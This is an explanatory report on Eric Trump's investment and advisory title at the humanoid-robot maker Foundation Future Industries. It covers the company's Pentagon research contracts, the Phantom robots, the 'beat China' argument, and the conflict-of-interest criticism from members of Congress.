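# Eric Trump's role at Foundation Future Industries, the humanoid-robot company with $24 million in Pentagon research contracts

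## The company, its robot and the announcement of April 2026

Foundation Future Industries (Foundation) is a San Francisco company that builds humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places and with tools made for people. It offers them to factories and armed forces. Eric Trump, a son of US President Donald Trump and executive vice president of the Trump Organization, has invested in Foundation and is its chief strategy advisor. On 23 April 2026, he and the company's chief executive appeared on Fox Business to promote its $24 million in Pentagon research contracts. "We have to win this race," he said of the competition with China, according to Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China*. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called the same contracts "corruption in plain sight", according to The Next Web's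 *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son wants...*.

### The founders and their business

Sankaet Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi started the company in April 2024, according to its pitch to investors, which CNBC obtained that June and described in a report also carried by NECN. Pathak, the chief executive, had earlier co-founded Synapse, which connected financial apps to banks. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, according to American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup*. LeBlanc had served 14 years in the US Marine Corps and then co-founded Cobalt Robotics, which made autonomous security guards. He was Foundation's president until it dismissed him in November 2026, and he has since sued it, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). Sethi was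 chief executive of Tribe Capital, the venture capital firm that led Foundation's first funding round of $11 million.

In 2024 the founders, using the name Foundation Robotics Labs, pitched investors on civilian robots that would take over human jobs "in factories, warehouses and eventually homes". Pathak was still talking about factories a year later, when he set out a plan for "infinite labor" in theCUBE's recorded interview *Sankaet Pathak, Foundation Future Industries* (2025). By December 2025 the emphasis had shifted, and Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025) introduced Foundation as a company with the US military as its customer. But Foundation's military business predated that publicity. In late 2024 the company had bought Boardwalk Robotics, a Florida robot maker, along with its government research contracts.

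Foundation now pursues both markets on different terms. Pathak told Reuters in July 2026 that industrial customers lease a robot for about $100,000 a year, while the government buys one for $300,000. The government models are for reconnaissance and moving materials. In April, The Next Web put the cost of a unit at about $150,000. There is no public explanation for the difference between that figure and the government price. Foundation also told Reuters that its robots helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025, but that figure does not show how much of the work on each car the robots did.

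### The Phantom MK-1

The robot in all these reports is the Phantom MK-1, Foundation's first model. It weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and moves at up to 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Published heights range from 5 feet 9 inches, in The Next Web and Assembly Magazine, to 5 feet 11 inches, on Foundation's website.

Sources differ by a factor of two on how much the robot can carry. Press reports and the robot catalogue Humanoid.Guide give 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, while Foundation's website gives 40 kilograms in one place and 20 in another. A Chinese report on the company, 刘 (2026), *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人*, gives 40 kilograms as the load for both arms together, so 20 kilograms may be the load for one arm. The safer figure for what the robot carries in practice is 44 pounds, which also appears in The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots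 in Ukraine*, a May 2026 report that drew on an interview with Pathak about field tests.

The robot's joints can turn or bend in 29 separate ways, known as degrees of freedom, 19 of them in the upper body. Electric motors drive the joints through cycloidal gears, in which a disc rolls around inside a ring of pins and converts the motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Foundation gives a peak turning force of 160 newton-metres, roughly what it takes to hold a 16-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre bar. It also says that an outside force of less than one newton-metre can push a joint backwards. A joint that gives way easily is less likely to crush what it meets, which matters for a machine that works near people. Low resistance also makes it easier to estimate the force on a joint from the motor itself, and Foundation says its joints need no separate force sensors.

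The MK-1 has eight cameras but no lidar, the laser scanner that many robots use to measure distances. It uses a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, in a system that The Next Web described as translating general instructions into motion. In designs of this type, the system would first break an order to fetch a crate into smaller tasks, such as walking to the crate, gripping it and carrying it back. Control software would then work out the joint movements for each task and correct them as the camera picture changed.

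A person supervises while this happens and can steer the robot remotely, which engineers call teleoperation. Foundation wants to reduce the need for that over time. Its stated policy is that human operators make the final decision to kill. Pathak, the chief executive, qualified this in May, saying that some armed uses would require human confirmation but that in certain urgent situations the robot would have to decide by itself.

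In late February 2026, a TIME reporter at Foundation's headquarters watched an MK-1 hold a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle. The Independent (Uganda) later republished the article, with additions, as *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). LeBlanc told TIME that the aim was for the robot to use any weapon a human can. *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026) summarised the article but presented this aim as an existing ability, saying that the robot "can operate" small arms up to the M-16. Holding a replica rifle indoors does not show that the robot can operate a real one, and The Next Web noted in April that no humanoid robot had yet fired a weapon in a conflict.

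The MK-1 has no waterproofing, and its batteries do not last long enough for sustained use in the field. Foundation designed its successor, the Phantom MK-2 (Fox Business calls it Phantom 2), to fix both faults. In a press release of 7 December 2026, Foundation Future Industries said that the MK-2 had launched in November, and that it is 6 feet tall, weighs about 195 pounds and can carry a sustained load of 200 pounds. If the load figure holds up in use, the MK-2 can carry more than its own weight and over four times the load usually quoted for the MK-1.

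### The announcement of 23 April 2026

Pathak and Eric Trump spoke on the Fox Business programme *Mornings with Maria*. In its article on the interview, the channel reported that Foundation had "recently secured the $24 million contract" for its Phantom robots and that the Pentagon wanted to test them. It also reported that the robots were meant to breach enemy sites and spare American lives. Pathak said the contract would strengthen American readiness on land, since the country was already competitive in the air. He also promised a stronger robot within a couple of months and mentioned construction and disaster relief as other uses.

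TIME had reported the $24 million by 13 March, almost six weeks before the 23 April broadcast, and Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* mentioned a "$24 million deal" on 3 April. The broadcast's audience was new, as was the sight of the president's son presenting the work on television.

Reports also disagree about what the $24 million covers. Fox Business described one contract to test the robots, as did *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. *Who is Sankaet Pathak* (Singh, 2026) described one contract to test the Phantom with the Marines. TIME had earlier reported research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force "worth a combined $24 million". The Next Web followed TIME, and in May it described the work as feasibility testing in inspection, logistics and weapons handling.

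TIME's version is the most convincing. It names the three services, and it fits with The Next Web's April report that Foundation inherited some of the contracts, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, when it bought Boardwalk Robotics. The $24 million therefore cannot be a single new award. The Marines probably entered the story because of one planned use of the robot. TIME reported that Foundation was due to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on forcing entry to buildings, where Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. The phrase "breach enemy sites" in the Fox Business article looks like a description of the same exercise. The Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy, so Navy money may well pay for the tests, but nothing in these reports suggests that it accounts for the whole $24 million.

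Whether the Pentagon signed one contract or several matters to the dispute about Eric Trump because he became an investor early in 2026. A single contract signed that spring would have come after his investment, whereas several agreements from different years could include some that predate it.

Under a research contract, the Pentagon pays a company to develop or test something and may receive a prototype, trial results or a report. Under a purchase order, it buys a stated number of finished machines at a stated price for its forces to use. Fox Business did not mention this distinction, although its article said the contract was for testing. The Next Web made it explicit in April, calling the $24 million "a research agreement, not a production order".

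The $24 million would be a modest sum even if it were for buying robots. At the government price Pathak quoted in July, it would pay for 80 of them if all of it went on hardware. The Next Web compared it with the ten-year, $20 billion Army contract that Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, won in March 2026.

### Timeline

- April 2024: Pathak, LeBlanc and Sethi start the company.
- June 2024: General Motors denies the business ties that Foundation claimed in its pitch to investors, as NECN reported.
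- August 2024: Pathak announces that Foundation has raised $11 million.
- Late 2024: Foundation buys Boardwalk Robotics.
- June 2025: Pathak presents the robots as factory labour in his interview with theCUBE.
- December 2025: Assembly Magazine reports that Foundation is developing humanoid robots for the US military.
- Early 2026: Eric Trump invests in Foundation.
- February 2026: Foundation sends two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine.
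- March 2026: TIME reports the $24 million in research contracts and Eric Trump's appointment as an adviser.
- 3 April 2026: Semafor reports a $24 million deal with the Pentagon.
- 23 April 2026: Eric Trump and Pathak promote the Pentagon work on Fox Business.
- May 2026: Foundation is aiming for front-line use by the US military within 12 to 18 months, The Next Web reports.
- 23 July 2026: Foundation announces that it will build the MK-2 with processors from the chipmaker AMD.
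- November 2026: Foundation launches the Phantom MK-2.
- 25 November 2026: Foundation dismisses LeBlanc.
- 3 December 2026: LeBlanc files a lawsuit over his dismissal, according to Violante (2026), in *Foundation Future Industries, stipendi saltati e CEO sotto accusa*.
- 7 December 2026: Foundation announces two new directors, one of them its largest investor, Dmitriy Chebotarev.

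## What Eric Trump's investment and advisory title consist of

Foundation has confirmed Eric Trump's investment and his title but has not published the amount, the terms or a description of the job. Reporters, members of Congress and his spokesperson have added details, and the spokesperson describes a much narrower role than the title suggests.

### When he invested and when he became an adviser

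In July 2026 Foundation told Reuters that Eric Trump had been an investor since early that year, Jain reported. His advisory title had become public in March, through Campbell's TIME article on the Phantom. *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026) called him "an investor and newly appointed chief strategic adviser", in a passage that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted. The TIME article ran in the issue of 23 March but was online by 11 March, when a blog carried an excerpt headed *Can AI replace human soldiers?* (2026).

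A Foundation spokesperson later told CNBC that Eric Trump was an investor before he became an adviser, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026). On these accounts, he invested no earlier than 1 January and became an adviser by about 10 March, so at most ten weeks separated the two. *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*, which appears to be an automated summary of a WIRED article, puts the appointment in March. That is consistent with these dates, but March may only be the month of TIME's report.

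If Eric Trump had received the title before investing, his stake could look like payment for joining. According to the spokesperson, he was first a backer who shared Foundation's goal of strengthening US manufacturing, and he took on a role afterwards. But the interval was so short that he and Pathak could have agreed on both in a single negotiation, in which case the order would mean little.

### His own money and American Ventures

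Eric Trump may have invested in Foundation in his own name, which is the natural meaning of the company's statement to Reuters. He may also have a share in money that came from American Ventures, an investment company linked to him and his brother Donald Trump Jr. On 4 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren, two other senators and Representative Robert Garcia wrote to the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, that Foundation was backed by American Ventures, which "counts both Trump Jr. and Eric Trump as investors" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

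The four legislators cited a June article in the magazine Financial Advisor. They gave no date or amount for the American Ventures investment, and their entry on Foundation did not mention a personal investment by Eric Trump or his title. Jain's report of the company's statement did not mention American Ventures. The two accounts may describe separate investments or the same one.

Dominari Holdings, a financial group headquartered in Trump Tower, owns most of American Ventures. The Financial Times reported in May 2026, in *Trump sons back $1bn vehicle targeting sectors championed by US president*, that American Ventures sets up separate investment vehicles and raises money for them from wealthy individuals and family offices to buy stakes in small listed companies and private ones. Each contributor owns part of a vehicle, which in turn owns part of the target company. By early April, American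 Ventures was managing $1.04 billion in 21 vehicles.

Eric Trump could profit from such a deal if he put money into the vehicle. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the brothers had invested in most of the vehicles, but the newspaper could not establish how much. An investor who had worked with Dominari called them "anchor investors" in most of the deals. The article did not mention Foundation, so the vehicle that backed it may be one of those without the brothers' money. The legislators described the brothers as investors in American Ventures, but that description covers the business as a whole and doesn't show whether they invested in this vehicle.

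He could also profit as a part-owner of Dominari. The brothers together own about 12 percent of Dominari, which owns 90 percent of American Ventures, so they indirectly own about 10.8 percent of American Ventures. The money in an investment vehicle belongs to the people who contributed it, so this interest does not give the brothers 10.8 percent of American Ventures' Foundation stake. If American Ventures earned $1 million in fees from a Foundation vehicle, their combined share would be about $108,000 before costs. A direct investment could earn far more. If the Foundation shares in a vehicle doubled in value, a $1 million contribution would gain another $1 million, less fees.

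The earliest American Ventures investments that the Financial Times listed date from June 2025, so American Ventures probably invested in Foundation after Foundation bought Boardwalk Robotics and its contracts. It is not known whether that money arrived before or after Eric Trump's own investment. His spokesperson told the newspaper that he was "a passive investor in American Ventures" with no part in managing it. If so, he may not have chosen Foundation as one of its investments. Passive investing does not explain his title at Foundation, which a passive investor would not need.

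### The size of the stake, his pay and the board

Neither Eric Trump nor Foundation has disclosed how much he invested or what he received for it. Foundation is a private company, so it does not have to publish a list of its shareholders. He may be an investor without yet owning shares, because start-ups often take money under agreements that turn into shares only at a later funding round.

Pathak holds most of Foundation's shares, according to CNBC reporting summarised in Economy Media's *Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup Foundation Misses Payroll, CNBC Says* (2026). Everyone else, including Eric Trump, American Ventures, Tribe Capital and the other founders, must therefore share less than half. The same article repeated an estimate by The Next Web that Foundation had raised roughly $21 million in total. The 2024 funding round accounts for $11 million of that, which leaves about $10 million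 from later investors. If Eric Trump and American Ventures bought new shares from the company, and if the estimate includes their money, they paid at most about $10 million between them. This limit would not apply to shares bought from an existing owner.

*Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) called Trump "a key investor" but gave no figure for his investment. The largest investor is Chebotarev, one of the directors appointed in December.

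There is no public record of a salary, fee, or grant of shares or options for Eric Trump's advisory work. Start-ups commonly pay advisers in shares or options. If Foundation paid him this way, he would hold a stake in addition to the one he bought.

Eric Trump had no seat on the board for most of this period. Pathak was the sole director in August 2025, according to court documents described by Focal News, and CNBC reported that he still was in mid-November 2026. There is no report that Eric Trump has joined the board since. Pathak controlled both the board and most of the shares, so he could make almost any decision alone until the new directors arrived in December. An adviser has no vote, so any influence Eric Trump had on the company's direction depended on Pathak's willingness to listen.

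### Whether Foundation employs him

Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, had written to the inspector general on his own on 8 May. In that letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), he said that Foundation "employs Eric Trump as Chief Strategy Advisor" and called the company "his employer". His only source for either phrase was Fox Business, which had introduced Eric Trump by that title. Companies also give the title to people who are not on the payroll.

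Reuters used the same verb in November, when Jeans (2026) wrote in *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* that Foundation "employs Eric Trump as chief strategy adviser". Jeans had seen emails from Pathak to the staff, but cited them for the company's unpaid wages and its hopes of new funding, not for Eric Trump's status.

It is fair to say that Foundation employs Eric Trump if that means only that it uses his services. In the stricter sense, an employee works under a company's direction for wages, and no contract or pay record has emerged to show that he does. The difference affects Garcia's concern that the Pentagon might be rewarding companies for bringing a member of the Trump family into their ownership "or directly onto their payroll". Foundation has confirmed that Eric Trump is an investor, so the point about ownership has a factual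 basis, but the one about the payroll does not yet.

### The title and the "no involvement" statement

In a statement to the Financial Times, which Economy Media quoted in November, a spokesperson for Eric Trump said that he had "no involvement" in Foundation's management, operations, strategic decisions or government contract work. This is hard to reconcile with his title of chief strategy advisor, and with an apparent summary of WIRED's article that says he joined to help with Foundation's "strategic direction".

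His visible work for the company has been promoting it. Besides giving the Fox Business interview, he made a similar comment to Fox News in April, according to Wilkins, for an article on Foundation's talks with the Department of Homeland Security about robots that would patrol the Mexican border. Both the interview and the article concerned work for the government. He is also more likely to contribute publicity than engineering or procurement advice, since he told Fox Business that he was "coming from hospitality", a remark Garcia quoted in his letter.

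The title and the denial are compatible if the position exists mainly for publicity. Foundation would gain a famous name and easier access to television, while Pathak made the decisions. All of Eric Trump's known activity and Pathak's control of the company fit this explanation. The title would then overstate the job, and the denial would be true as long as praising a contract on television does not count as "government contract work".

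Another possibility is that he advises Pathak in private and the spokesperson meant only that he does not make the decisions. His title would then have its normal meaning, but the denial would hold only on a narrow reading, because most people would regard advice on a decision as involvement in it. Or his role may have shrunk after the April broadcasts without a change in his title, which Foundation still used in July and *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit as CEO Fires Co-Founder* (Faisal, 2026) repeated on 6 December.

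The evidence is strongest for a publicity role, but publicity is also the only kind of work that outsiders can easily see. Private advice or a phone call to an official would leave no public trace. In May, Donald Trump Jr.'s spokesperson told the Financial Times that Trump Jr. does not deal with the federal government on behalf of any company he invests in or advises. The article included no such assurance about Eric Trump. The later statement about Foundation rules out "government contract work", which is narrower than all contact with the government.

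In November, the South Korean conglomerate Base Group, which already had ties to the Trump family, was preparing to invest $150 million in Foundation. Democratic senators had asked in August about a $2 million payment Base Group had made, according to Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), the Korea Times version of Jeans's story. No one has shown that Eric Trump brought Base Group to Foundation. If he did, the claim that he has no involvement in management would be hard to defend.

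### What a stake could be worth

Any estimate of what Eric Trump might gain has to assume a size for his stake. CNBC reported that Foundation had been trying since at least January to raise money at a valuation of $3 billion. At that valuation, a hypothetical 1 percent stake would be worth $30 million, more than the company's $24 million in research contracts. At the $3.4 billion valuation Wilkins gave, it would be worth $34 million.

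The contracts would bring the same shareholder very little directly. The $24 million is revenue, and Foundation has to spend money on the research to earn it. Even if every dollar were profit and the company paid it all out to shareholders, a 1 percent holder would receive $240,000, less than a hundredth of $30 million.

The $30 million figure assumes that the $3 billion valuation excludes the new investors' money. The Next Web reported that Foundation wanted to raise $500 million. If that money came on top of the $3 billion, a 1 percent holding would shrink to about 0.86 percent of a company worth $3.5 billion, which is still $30 million. If the $3 billion already included the $500 million, the existing shares would be worth $2.5 billion and 1 percent of them would be worth $25 million, slightly more than the $24 million in contracts.

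His profit would also depend on the price he paid, which he has not disclosed. Someone who bought 1 percent of the company at a $300 million valuation would have paid $3 million and would be $27 million ahead at the $3 billion valuation, while someone who bought at $3 billion would have gained nothing. Foundation was already seeking the higher valuation around the time he invested, but investors do not always pay the asking price, and early backers sometimes get better terms.

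The contracts can still help a shareholder by supporting the company's valuation. Investors value a young company largely on what they expect it to sell later, and research work for three armed services suggests that larger orders could follow. Publicity can also support the valuation. If a television appearance helped Foundation raise money at the valuation it wanted, a 1 percent shareholder could gain far more than 1 percent of another $24 million in research revenue.

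Turning such a gain into cash would require a buyer for the shares or a stock market listing. The Financial Times reported that Dominari has arranged several mergers between small listed companies and private ones backed by American Ventures, giving the private companies a quick route to the stock market. No such plan for Foundation has come to light. The company had not completed the funding round by early December, when it was behind on wages and Pathak was looking for a bridge loan. A 1 percent stake would be worth $30 million only if he found investors willing to pay the price he was asking.

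## The argument that the United States must beat China to humanoid robots

In his April interview on Fox Business, Eric Trump gave a patriotic reason for investing in Foundation. He argued that China is working on humanoid robots and the United States has to get ahead of it. Foundation's founders have added military and moral arguments, some of which fit poorly with his.

### The interview on *Mornings with Maria*

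The host, Maria Bartiromo, gave Pathak and Eric Trump more than ten minutes, according to Media Matters' *Fox's Maria Bartiromo celebrates the president’s son’s company winning a Pentagon contract* (2026), a hostile account by a group that monitors conservative media. She congratulated them on the contract and asked Eric Trump two questions, one about how he got involved and what attracted him to the company, and the other about how the hospitality business might use robots. As an example, she described a hospital robot that collects equipment from a loading dock and delivers it.

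Explaining his involvement, Eric Trump said, "We better be winning this race in the United States of America," and called the country the greatest economy in the world. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, reported that he also compared robotics with cryptocurrency and credited himself with helping the country win in crypto by investing early. The site paraphrased this comparison, so his exact claim is uncertain.

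He then described meeting the robots, which bump fists, give high fives and follow commands. He expected them to change industry, the military and hospitality, and called their uses "unlimited". Transcripts differ on what he said would cause these changes. Common Dreams has "AI economy", while The New Republic's *Eric Trump Brags About $24 Million Pentagon Deal His Company Landed* has "A.I. autonomy", which makes more sense right after a remark about robots following commands.

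Fox Business reported that the pressure to surpass China led Eric Trump to invest, and that he had seen the robots in action and believed they could reshape military operations. He also wanted to beat China in drones and other advanced technology, according to Benzinga's *Elizabeth Warren Sounds Alarm On Eric Trump-Linked Company Getting Pentagon Deal*. He made a similar argument about AI at the 2026 AIM Summit in London, where he said that America must win the AI race, then that the Western world must, and encouraged Britain to solve its power shortage, according to a transcript on PolitiQuote's *Eric Trump* page.

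The New Republic pointed out that he did not explain on Fox Business how Foundation had won its contract. He also offered no evidence about China's robots, though Bartiromo did not ask for any in either of her questions.

### Pathak's case for a lead on land

Pathak made most of the military points. He called for readiness on land because, he said, China was making strides in autonomous machines for land and air. He also said, "You cannot build a utopia and then not defend it." That is a reason to spend on defence, but it doesn't show that humanoid robots are a better defence than tanks, drones or more soldiers.

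Being first matters most if an early lead tends to grow. In the TIME article that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, Pathak described two ways this could happen: lower costs and experience in the field. He expects each robot to cost less than $20,000 once Foundation has built half a million of them. A country that reached that scale could build 15 robots for the $300,000 that the US government now pays for one. Foundation also wants its robots at the front so that it can improve them through a "feedback loop" of real use, and an army that started earlier would learn earlier.

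Eric Trump's list of civilian uses fits this argument because factories and hotels could provide the volume of orders that an army alone might not. He did not make the connection on air, but it is the best reason for bringing up hospitality in a conversation about China. The argument explains why a lead would be valuable, but it would apply equally to a Chinese manufacturer and does not explain why Foundation would be the company to win that lead.

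Pathak does not seem to want China to lose. He told TIME that an arms race in humanoid soldiers was "already happening", and that a cold war was "genuinely a good thing" because it forced everyone to innovate quickly. He wanted both China and America to have humanoid robots. This is hard to reconcile with Eric Trump's insistence on winning, unless Pathak wants a close rivalry in which the United States stays slightly ahead. On that view, the main danger is that China has humanoid soldiers and the United States has none, and finishing a year behind would be tolerable. This claim is more modest than "we must win this race" and easier to defend.

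### LeBlanc's moral argument

LeBlanc's main argument does not depend on China. A former Marine who had taken part in more than 300 combat missions, he told Campbell, the TIME reporter, that there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". An army can replace a destroyed robot but not a dead soldier. TIME's summary of the case added that robots feel neither fear nor fatigue, can work amid radiation or chemical weapons, and would avoid the war crimes that soldiers commit under stress.

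Pathak has made a similar argument about dangerous work in general, telling CNBC that replacing people in such jobs would be the "highest net good" robotics could achieve, as eWeek reported. In an interview described in John Koetsier's *Humanoid Robots For War And Work*, he said he wanted to give the US military "smarter tools". He explained that the Phantom could be the "first body in" on a dangerous operation, scouting a building before soldiers entered it.

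None of this requires a robot with legs, since a tracked or wheeled machine can also take a soldier's place. TIME described three Russian soldiers surrendering to an armed Ukrainian ground robot in January. LeBlanc argued that humanoids could use the heavy machine guns, grenade launchers and Humvees that the US military already owns in large numbers, because these were designed for human bodies, while other robots would need their own equipment. He also argued that humanoids could enter low bunkers that drones cannot reach, and that a heat signature like a person's might confuse enemy surveillance. But The Next Web wrote that the battlefield so far "favours wheels over legs".

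LeBlanc also believes that huge humanoid armies would cancel each other out, much as nuclear arsenals do, making escalation less likely. In this view, battles between machines would become an economic contest. But that balance requires armies of comparable strength. If the United States won the race as decisively as Eric Trump wants, American robots would be fighting human soldiers.

Critics reply that sparing soldiers could make wars more common. "The human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war," Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told TIME. The magazine gave the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending a crewed American warship to break it would be a grave step, while sending an unmanned submersible would feel less confrontational, and so would China's decision to sink it. Each government might therefore take a risk it would otherwise avoid, and the exchange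 could grow into a full war.

This objection challenges the basis of LeBlanc's argument, because LeBlanc counts the lives that robots would save in a war that happens anyway. If robots halved the deaths in each war but more than doubled the number of wars, more people would die overall. Civilians could fare worst, since they would still live where the robots fought. Nobody can yet estimate either effect for humanoids, because none has fought in a war.

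Peter Asaro, a roboticist and philosopher who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, objects on different grounds. He told TIME that the issue was human dignity, because machines are not moral agents and will never understand the ethical implications of what they do. His objection is strongest against a robot that chooses whom to kill, and has little force against one that carries supplies or places explosives on a door under a person's control. LeBlanc's moral case is therefore most persuasive for the support work that Foundation's robots have tried. But LeBlanc's ambitions went well beyond support work, and in November he described the MK-2 as ready to engage enemies with machine guns in Ukraine (McGreevy, 2026, *Eric Trump-partnered robotics CEO addresses 'Terminator' fears as he sends combat humanoids*).

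### Border patrols and a possible sale to Israel

Foundation has also sought customers whose needs have little to do with China. In March LeBlanc told TIME that the company was in "very close contact" with the Department of Homeland Security about patrols on the Mexican border. Pathak gave a detailed pitch in *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*, a Fox News article of 16 August (Picasso, 2026), and said Foundation had already demonstrated its technology to department officials.

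Under his plan, robots would patrol rough ground around the clock, map it and distinguish people from other obstacles. A robot that detected a possible crossing would alert an officer, who would decide what to do. Foundation would also explore using the robots in tunnels. Pathak said that the company would arm the robots if the federal government asked, but he did not expect them to make enforcement decisions alone in the near future.

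Pathak's main argument was that if drones and watchtowers could do everything, there would be no need for people at the border. But border officers also question people and make arrests, which he was not proposing to hand over to robots, so their presence does not prove that there is a gap in surveillance for humanoids to fill.

Pathak said that a pilot could begin the next day, despite the MK-1's poor resistance to weather. The Department of Homeland Security told Fox News that it had no pilots, active prime contracts or other agreements with Foundation. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, therefore overstated the department's interest, since the evidence shows only that Foundation was seeking a customer.

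The border is an attractive market for Foundation. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) gave the border's length as roughly 1,950 miles. At the government price of $300,000 each, one robot per mile would bring Foundation about $585 million, roughly 24 times the value of its Pentagon research contracts. eWeek also warned that a robot that lost power or misidentified someone could create new problems for the officers it was supposed to help.

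Eric Trump does not appear to have promoted the border plan. In November, Wilkins quoted him as telling Fox, "We have to win robotics in the United States of America," and linked the remark to Picasso's article. Wilkins dated the article to April, but it came out in August and does not quote Eric Trump. The remark may come from the April broadcast, which was about China and the Pentagon.

McGreevy reported that by 13 November Foundation was also in talks to ship robots to Israel. A sale to an ally could help the company increase production and learn from use in the field. It would lend less support to the "America First" argument, since robots in Israel would not directly make American forces readier.

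### The premises of the race argument

The case for backing Foundation as a way to beat China has four premises:

1. China is building humanoid robots that its armed forces could use.
2. Such robots will matter in land warfare, so the United States cannot afford to fall behind.
3. Private American money must speed up the work.
4. Foundation is a good company to put that money into.

In Fox Business' account, Eric Trump asserted that China was a serious rival without giving evidence, and Pathak backed him up without naming a Chinese robot. They could have cited, for example, a humanoid for military tasks that The Next Web reports China demonstrated in Nanjing.

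Eric Trump based his case for the military value of humanoids on having seen them in action. A robot that returns a fist bump can respond to a person standing in front of it, but this doesn't show how it would cope with mud or gunfire. LeBlanc made the substantive arguments for military use, which concerned bunkers and existing weapons.

The cryptocurrency comparison is the closest Eric Trump came to arguing that private money must speed up the work. Early backers can help a new industry grow, but a military robot gives the country nothing until it works in the field, whereas early cryptocurrency investors can profit just from a rising price. It is also unclear whether the industry was short of money. Venture capital investment in defence technology reached a record $49.1 billion in 2025, nearly double the year before, according to The Next Web. Foundation itself was short of cash by November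 2026, but that is a national problem only if the company is unusually good at what it does.

On that question, Eric Trump again gave his own impression of the robots. Pathak, who is selling them, predicted on air that Foundation's next model would be the strongest humanoid anywhere, "including China".

Even if all four premises are true, they do not settle whether a president's son should own part of the company. They are reasons for any American to invest, and another investor's money would pay for the same robots. To justify his own stake, Eric Trump would have to show that Foundation could not have found the money or the publicity elsewhere. He did bring it publicity, but largely because of the family connection his critics object to. The urgency of the race does not justify his stake either, because if the Pentagon needs the best robots quickly, it has all the more reason to keep family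 connections out of the decision about who builds them.

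## The argument that the arrangement is a conflict of interest, and the replies

Critics of Eric Trump's role believe his family connection has influenced, or will influence, the Pentagon's decisions about Foundation. A conflict of interest exists when someone with public power, or someone close to them, could gain privately from how that power is used. Donald Trump is commander-in-chief, and his son has money in a company the Pentagon pays. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, even if every official has behaved perfectly. Whether it has affected any award is a separate and more serious question.

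### "Corruption in plain sight"

Warren used this phrase after the Fox Business interview of 23 April. She also accused the Pentagon of acting as a "cash machine for Trump's kids", according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026), a repost of an MSN news summary. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said that "Eric Trump gets a massive Pentagon contract" and that the family were "all cashing in". Schiff was wrong that the contract went to Eric Trump. The Pentagon is paying Foundation, in which Trump is one of several investors.

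The phrase "in plain sight" is partly accurate. Eric Trump promoted the work on national television and has not hidden his title, but the size and terms of his investment are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much he stands to gain. "Corruption" is a stronger claim because it means someone misused public power for private profit. No evidence had surfaced by August that either brother had used political connections improperly on behalf of their companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies*, which carried the Washington Post's reporting.

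White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said there were "no conflicts of interest" and called the accusation the "same, tired narrative" that Democrats had pushed for a decade. Her denial holds only if "conflict of interest" means proven wrongdoing or a breach of a particular law. She also said the president acts in the public's best interest, but much of the critics' case concerns the officials far below him who make most contract decisions.

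Other critics pointed to Eric Trump's lack of experience in the field. Ron Filipkowski, editor-in-chief of the news site MeidasTouch, said that a president's son who "was never involved in this industry" before his father took office should not be getting Pentagon contracts, Common Dreams reported. A spokesperson for the brothers later said in ABC News's *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) that they were "experienced business leaders" who had invested in many industries for decades. That is a fair defence of his right to invest in Foundation, but it does not explain why the company wanted Eric Trump, a hotel executive, as its chief strategy advisor.

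Besides the president's opponents, the critics include Ty Cobb, a lawyer for Trump during his first term. In November, *First-Term Trump Lawyer Goes Nuclear on President's Family* (Palmer, 2026) reported that Cobb had attacked the family's deals.

### The letters to the Pentagon's watchdog

In a letter on 8 May, which House Oversight Democrats published, Garcia asked the inspector general, Platte B. Moring III, to investigate Pentagon contracts that affect the Trump family's finances. His main example was the drone maker Powerus, which announced in March that the brothers were backing it and on 30 April announced its first contract to supply interceptor drones to the Pentagon. Garcia presented Foundation as a second such case.

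He asked whether current safeguards can stop political appointees from directing contracts to companies in which the president's family has a financial interest, and what prevents officials from sharing plans with the family or considering its interests when they choose a supplier. Moring was then to identify the Pentagon's current agreements with such companies and determine whether officials had followed the rules and checked each award for conflicts.

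Garcia listed twelve companies as a starting point: Anduril Industries, Cerebras Systems, PsiQuantum, Unusual Machines, Axiom Space, Firehawk Aerospace, Vulcan Elements, ReElement Technologies, Intech Industries, Mixed Martial Arts Group, Foundation and Powerus. They have little in common beyond the family connection. PsiQuantum, for example, works on quantum computers, while Vulcan Elements is a rare earth start-up.

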